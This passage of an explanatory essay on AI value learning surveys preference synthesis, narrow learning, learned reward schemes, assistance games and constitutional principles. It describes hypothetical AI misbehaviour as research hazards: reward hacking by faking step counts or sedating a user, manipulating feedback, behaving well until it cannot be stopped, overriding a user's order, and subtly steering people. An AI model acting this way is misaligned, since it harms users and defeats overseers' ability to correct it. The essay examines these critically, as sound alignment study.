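The questions in the first step have to be brief, because a long description could lead Ruth towards an answer. Even a brief question can prompt a chain of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of a relic threatened by the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters could save it, with a 10 percent chance that all of them die. Someone deciding whether the firefighters should go in probably consults several mental models, so her answer is already a small synthesis.

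Armstrong treats *identity preferences*, which are preferences about the kind of person one is, separately from preferences about the world because he thinks they are more fragile. By default, the method adds up preferences about the world but combines identity preferences so that none loses too much. One way to do this is a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score. Suppose Ruth wants to be a good cook and a good sister. One plan scores 9 and 1 on these, and another scores 4 and 5. The first plan has the higher sum, 10 against 9, but the smooth minimum −log(e^(−x) + e^(−y)) is about 1.0 for the first and 3.7 for the second, so the second wins.

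The method also removes preferences that rest on false beliefs. If Ruth wants a bread machine only because she wrongly thinks it will save her time, the synthesis keeps her wish to save time but drops her wish for the machine.

The result is still a utility function, which Armstrong chooses for its stability, though he doesn't claim that people have one. Someone with circular preferences might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, until she notices the circle and stops wherever she happens to be. He would rather resolve such preferences deliberately than leave the outcome to the order of the offers. He is also wary of refining a person's values until they are perfectly consistent, since very simple values are easy to make consistent and much could be lost in the process. He aims for an adequate synthesis that stays close to the person's original values.

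In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, Armstrong reports that his earlier method of combining the fragments by summing weighted utilities fails. Suppose Ruth prefers cake to pie, pie to biscuits and pie to jelly, all equally strongly, and each comparison gives ½ to the winner and −½ to the loser. Cake gets ½. Pie gets −½ + ½ + ½, which is also ½. The method rates them as equal, although Ruth prefers cake when comparing them directly. If the assistant also asked her to compare cake with biscuits and with jelly, and cake won both, cake would rise to 1½ and rank above pie, but asking about every pair would take 4,950 questions for 100 desserts.

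Armstrong tried something similar by hand when he ranked the Star Wars films. He found that the ranking hadn't existed until he made it, and that in another mood he would have made a substantially different one. *Full toy model for preference learning* gives a complete demonstration with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. Armstrong designed the robot himself because he couldn't find an existing agent that was transparent enough, and a person's mental models are much harder to inspect.

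In the interview, Armstrong says that contradictory, changeable and manipulable values are relatively easy to deal with, but underdefined ones are not. For example, when an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, some people see a tyranny to resist and others see a bad government to vote out. The case has features of both, and people may have no preference about it until somebody makes them choose. Armstrong therefore recommends avoiding futures in which our moral categories break down. This doesn't rule out futuristic technology. The world of *Star Trek* would be fine, because its characters face choices that we already have concepts for.

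### Objections to the synthesis

Charlie Steiner is sympathetic to the project but raises several objections in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*. He thinks Armstrong's plan contains too many parts designed by hand in advance, and he compares it to early work on image recognition. Researchers there spent years designing features by hand, but finally succeeded with much larger models that used more computing power and almost no hand-designed features.

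He also suspects that the first step hides much of the difficulty. To collect a partial preference, the learner needs both Ruth's answer and the mental model behind it. When she says she would enjoy cake, it has to work out whether she is imagining a slice after dinner or a birthday party. A machine that could do this reliably would already understand people very well, and Armstrong's plan includes no method for building one. Armstrong agrees that this part matters most and expects progress on it to come from neuroscience and experiments.

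The third objection concerns meta-preferences. Steiner observes that people often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. Ruth might say that her long-term plans should always win, without having considered a life in which she never eats cake again. Such an error is more serious than a mistaken judgement about cake because it affects every preference below it. Armstrong's approach offers some protection, because strong ordinary preferences can outweigh a bad rule. If the rule led to a miserable life, many of Ruth's other preferences would count against it. This works only if the learner has collected those preferences and given them about the right weights.

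Steiner adds that a learner trained only to predict people won't necessarily use their concepts. With enough computing power, it would predict better by modeling people in more detail than they model themselves. The difference matters when the world changes. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but a learner that had recorded her health as a certain state of her organs would try to prevent it. Language models have since learned, by predicting text, to use words like "healthy" much as people do, which makes this worry less pressing in practice. But their success doesn't refute Steiner's argument, which was about learners with nearly unlimited resources.

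A commenter replied that this is the ordinary problem of generalising from examples, which machine learning has to solve anyway. The commenter suggested that the learner could ask people about cases where reasonable ways of extending its data disagree, much as in concept extrapolation. Steiner answered that people aren't reliable about remote cases either, because they contradict themselves and haven't had enough time to think. The proposal seems right for Ruth's dessert, but Steiner's objection seems right for the futures that Armstrong would rather avoid.

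Ruth might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if a machine tells people "this is what you really prefer", they will almost inevitably answer "no". He suggests involving them in the construction, and mentions letting the machine subtly steer them towards the finished function if we are confident that the function is safe. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the machine less. This is a good objection, and the suggestion also fits badly with a method that tries so hard to keep its questions from influencing anyone. Armstrong put the chance that the method would work at a little over 10 percent, but thought it 95 percent likely that some of its ideas would help other methods.

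### Learning only what the task needs

A much less demanding approach is to learn what Ruth wants from the assistant in one area, without expecting the result to apply elsewhere. Rohin Shah calls this *narrow value learning*, as opposed to ambitious value learning, which looks for a function covering all her values. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, he says that the ambitious kind is difficult and probably not what researchers should aim for.

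He defines the narrow kind by the behaviour it produces, so the learner need not represent anyone's values. It could imitate Ruth. It could also learn from her comparisons between pieces of behaviour, and might then become better at the task than she is. Her declarations only have to be right about the task. Shah counts nearly all work on preference learning as narrow, including most inverse reinforcement learning.

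Learning a reward function can still be useful for a narrow task, even if the aim is only to copy someone. Suppose Ruth makes soup on half her evenings and puff pastry on the other half, and the assistant can copy how she makes soup but not pastry. An assistant that imitates her directly will attempt pastry half the time and ruin it. An assistant that learns a reward function can conclude that soup is reasonably good, since she keeps making it, and make only soup.

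Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a single reward number appropriate for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort and face no sharp moral dilemmas. If a system of limited power maximises a badly learned function in such a task, the damage should also be limited. To cover several contexts, a designer could learn a separate reward function for each value, such as accuracy or brevity, and weight these functions differently in each context. The user could switch between these settings herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as solving several narrow problems and combining the solutions.

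Combining the reward functions for Ruth's kitchen and her savings raises the scale problem, because they don't determine how much money a better dinner is worth. Narrowness also comes in degrees. Learning which food she likes is very narrow, while learning her life goals and helping her achieve them is almost as demanding as the ambitious project. A designer who keeps extending a narrow assistant may end up taking on the ambitious project without having decided to.

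The assistant could try to avoid this by protecting things that are useful for almost any goal, such as Ruth's money, health and free time, and leaving the goals to her. It would still sometimes have to trade these things against each other. In a familiar situation it can copy the trade-offs she usually makes, but in a new one it is hard to say how much an hour is worth in pounds without some idea of what she would do with the time or the money.

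### Stating a goal and correcting it

A user could also state the goal in ordinary words and let the machine work out a reward function for it. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton sketched such a scheme in a 2025 book chapter. Steven Byrnes quotes the passage and criticises the scheme in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

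Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, and to get their rewards from measurable quantities such as heart rates, exam results, costs or energy use. No single quantity would make an agent do whatever its user wants. They therefore propose a neural network that receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward. If the user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", the reward might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If she wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be her exam results.

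Her first declaration selects a reward function, as in the classical setup, except that the network constructs the function instead of choosing it from a list of candidates written in advance. Later declarations, such as reports of how satisfied she is, correct it. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. The agent maximises the measured quantities, while the system adjusts how it combines them so as to maximise the user's feedback. A small amount of feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

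Byrnes objects that an agent could improve the measured quantities without giving the user what she had in mind. An agent rewarded for steps could attach her tracker to a paint shaker, one rewarded for sleep could drug her, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner.

Feedback on how the quantities are combined may not fix this. Suppose Ruth's assistant gets one point for every thousand steps on her tracker and one for every hour of sleep. On a good day she walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for 8 hours, which earns 16 points. If the assistant straps the tracker to the food mixer, it records 40,000 steps and earns 48 points with the same sleep. Ruth complains, and the system cuts the weight on steps to a tenth. The good day now earns 8.8 points, but the mixer day earns 12, and it will score higher at any positive weight. If the weight falls to zero, only sleep counts, and the assistant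 has a reason to sedate her. Byrnes makes the same point about a system that adjusts a hundred such weights. If every available combination leads to bad behaviour, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

An agent can also manipulate the feedback it receives. Silver suggested in a podcast that an agent that understood people's signs of distress would change course as soon as it began to upset them. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could force people to hide them, or alter the people. This is the same problem as riggable learning, but in a system whose reward is meant to keep changing in response to the user.

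In practice, developers would notice the mixer, switch the agent off and change the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works well today and will for a while, but he expects it to fail once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by behaving well until they can no longer be stopped. Limiting the goal to "improve my fitness over the next hour" would remove much of the motive for such plans, but also the ability to make good long-term plans, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's agents.

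Byrnes argues that even a perfect reward function might not be enough, because an agent of this kind chooses plans using a learned estimate of long-run value, which can be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because she doesn't want to become an addict, and so never experiences the reward that might change her mind. We approve of her decision, but an agent could likewise avoid the rewards its programmer was relying on to control it.

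Byrnes invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function and promises to show how an agent could exploit it, but he doesn't prove that every such scheme must fail. Skalse and colleagues partly support him with their theorem that a proxy is strictly safe only if it ranks policies as the true reward does. Byrnes also concedes that Silver and Sutton's description is vague and that he may have misread it. A network with a camera could tell a mixer from a walk, so the simple tricks might stop working. Silver says that they don't have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains. Their sketch is probably adequate for a fitness coach that can only send messages, but much less so for an agent that can act freely in Ruth's house over several years.

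### Remaining uncertain

In the schemes so far, the learner acts on the reward function it currently has. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *assistance game* in 2016, in which the learner takes its uncertainty about the reward function into account when it acts. The person and the learner receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the learner has a reason to ask her questions and to let her stop it.

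Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to throw out a pile of Ruth's old newspapers. It thinks there is a 0.8 probability that she would be glad of the space, in which case throwing them out is worth 4. Otherwise she is keeping them for a reason, and throwing them out is worth −6. Leaving them alone is worth 0. The assistant can act at once, or it can tell her its plan and let her stop it.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.
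- Telling her first is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2, if she always decides correctly.

In general, if u is the unknown value of an action to Ruth, telling her first is worth the expected value of max(u, 0). This is at least as high as the expected value of either acting at once or doing nothing. The assistant gains 1.2 here by deferring to her, so it will defer unless interrupting her would reduce the value by more than that.

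As with any question, the gain from telling her first shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. Suppose it has watched her throw out newspapers for years and now thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that she wants the pile. Telling her first then gains just 0.06, so the assistant won't do it if interrupting her has even a small downside.

It may also stop obeying her. Suppose Ruth makes the wrong decision one time in ten, in either direction, and she tells the assistant to leave the pile alone. By Bayes' rule:

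| | Assistant unsure | Assistant nearly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she wants the pile, before she speaks | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| The same, after she says "leave it" | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Expected value of throwing it out anyway | −2.9 | 3.2 |
| What the assistant does | leaves the pile | throws it out |

The assistant that is nearly certain treats her order as a mistake. If its probabilities are right, it serves her better than she would serve herself.

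The danger is that the machine's probabilities may be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a dispute about this between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads. MIRI objects that a machine defers to people only while it expects to learn something from them, and that once it expects to learn nothing more, it has no reason to let them interfere. This is called the *problem of fully updated deference*.

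The post gives the example of a machine that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it would value their opinion, but only about the colour. Similarly, an assistant that is certain Ruth wants an empty house, and unsure only about which room to empty first, will ask her where to start. If she objects to the whole plan, none of its candidate reward functions can explain her objection, so the assistant has to interpret it as a mistake or as a comment on the order of the rooms.

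Asking and deferring therefore work as long as the true reward function is among the candidates, the error model is roughly right, and the assistant is still uncertain about something Ruth knows. A designer can help by starting with a wide range of candidates and making the assistant slow to become certain. In the interview, Armstrong also expects uncertainty to produce caution, because a machine that knows people would hate to lose something important, but not what it is, has a reason to preserve anything that might be valuable. But both protections depend on how the designer set up the uncertainty, and the person can't fix a bad setup by making more declarations if the machine misinterprets all of them.

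The game also assumes that Ruth knows the reward function. But when she can't rank a job abroad against staying near her mother, she has no hidden answer to give, and asking her more questions will only press her to produce one.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from such cases that a person's preferences are the wrong target for a machine that helps her over many years. They want machines to meet the standards appropriate to their role. If the assistant keeps Ruth's accounts, for example, it should meet the standards of a good bookkeeper. Ruth might prefer the accounts to show a smaller profit, but a good bookkeeper wouldn't falsify them.

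They argue that developers of language models already do something like this, although the developers describe it as learning human preferences. The people who compare two answers during training are usually judging which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, as the developer has asked them to, rather than which one they want for themselves. The model learns an approximation of those standards from their comparisons. A declaration here is a judgment of how well something meets a standard, so Ruth can make one about an answer she has no use for.

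For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest what this might include. The assistant would admit its ignorance of Ruth's preferences and wouldn't assume that those from one context apply in another. When she can't compare her options, as with the job abroad, it would help her understand them without pretending to know which is better. It would respect the values behind her requests, even when a request conflicts with them, and would let those values change without manipulating them. It would also take other people into account. If she were angry and wanted to hurt someone, it might try to talk her out of it and might refuse to help.

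This proposal handles several problems that a complete reward function could not. The designer doesn't have to assign a number to every possible life, and the proposal allows for options that nobody can rank. The designer can also include the rule against drugging Ruth's tea, since no good assistant would do that, even if it would curb her cravings.

But the assistant still has to learn a lot about Ruth, because it can't help her without knowing what she likes for dinner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this as a separate task from learning how to assist. The two tasks are hard to separate in the cases that matter most. For example, a good assistant doesn't manipulate, but a standard that forbids manipulation doesn't specify which changes in a person's values are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to distinguish these from illegitimate ones.

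Training a machine to meet a standard also requires a measure of how well it does, usually another learned reward function. This function covers "being a good assistant" instead of "everything Ruth values". That is a smaller target, and many people can give evidence about it, but the machine can still exploit errors in the function. Somebody also has to set the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on them. Ruth would have a say, but she might not get the assistant she would have chosen.

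### Written principles

Developers of language models now write many of these standards down. In *constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle, and revises it. The developer trains the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and the developer trains a reward model on these comparisons. The written principles thus replace many of the individual human judgements used in ordinary training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this method among the first steps towards training on explicit standards. They also mention a collective version, in which members of the public help choose the principles.

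Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. Both are declarations in the sense used here, but they state a developer's aims for its product, not any one user's values. They leave room for a user's wishes within limits the developer sets. If Ruth's assistant runs on such a model, she can change how bluntly it writes to her colleague but can't remove those limits.

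A principle covers more situations than an instruction, so it has the same advantages and risks as a description like "food is good". Its words have to keep their meaning from one domain to the next. "Avoid harm" is fairly clear when Ruth asks about mixing cleaning products, but less clear when she asks for an honest opinion of her sister's novel. A surgeon who followed it literally could not operate. The developer may have had only some of these cases in mind.

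Principles can also conflict. Respecting Ruth's decisions and protecting her health both sound right, but they conflict when she asks for help with a dangerous diet. Twenty principles form 190 pairs, and a document that ranked every pair would still need exceptions, because whether honesty matters more than preventing harm might depend on how much of each is at stake. Unless the document gives each principle a weight, the model has to supply the weights, which will come partly from its training data.

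Pitis and colleagues found that the models they tested could mostly apply a written one-sentence criterion, but each criterion was specific to its case. Applying one general principle consistently to cooking, medicine and money is harder, because the model also has to work out what the principle implies in each area.

Ruth could write principles of her own, such as "ask me before you throw anything away". This one is easy to follow and would have saved the newspapers. "Help me to be a better sister" covers much more of what she cares about, but leaves the assistant to decide what a better sister would do.
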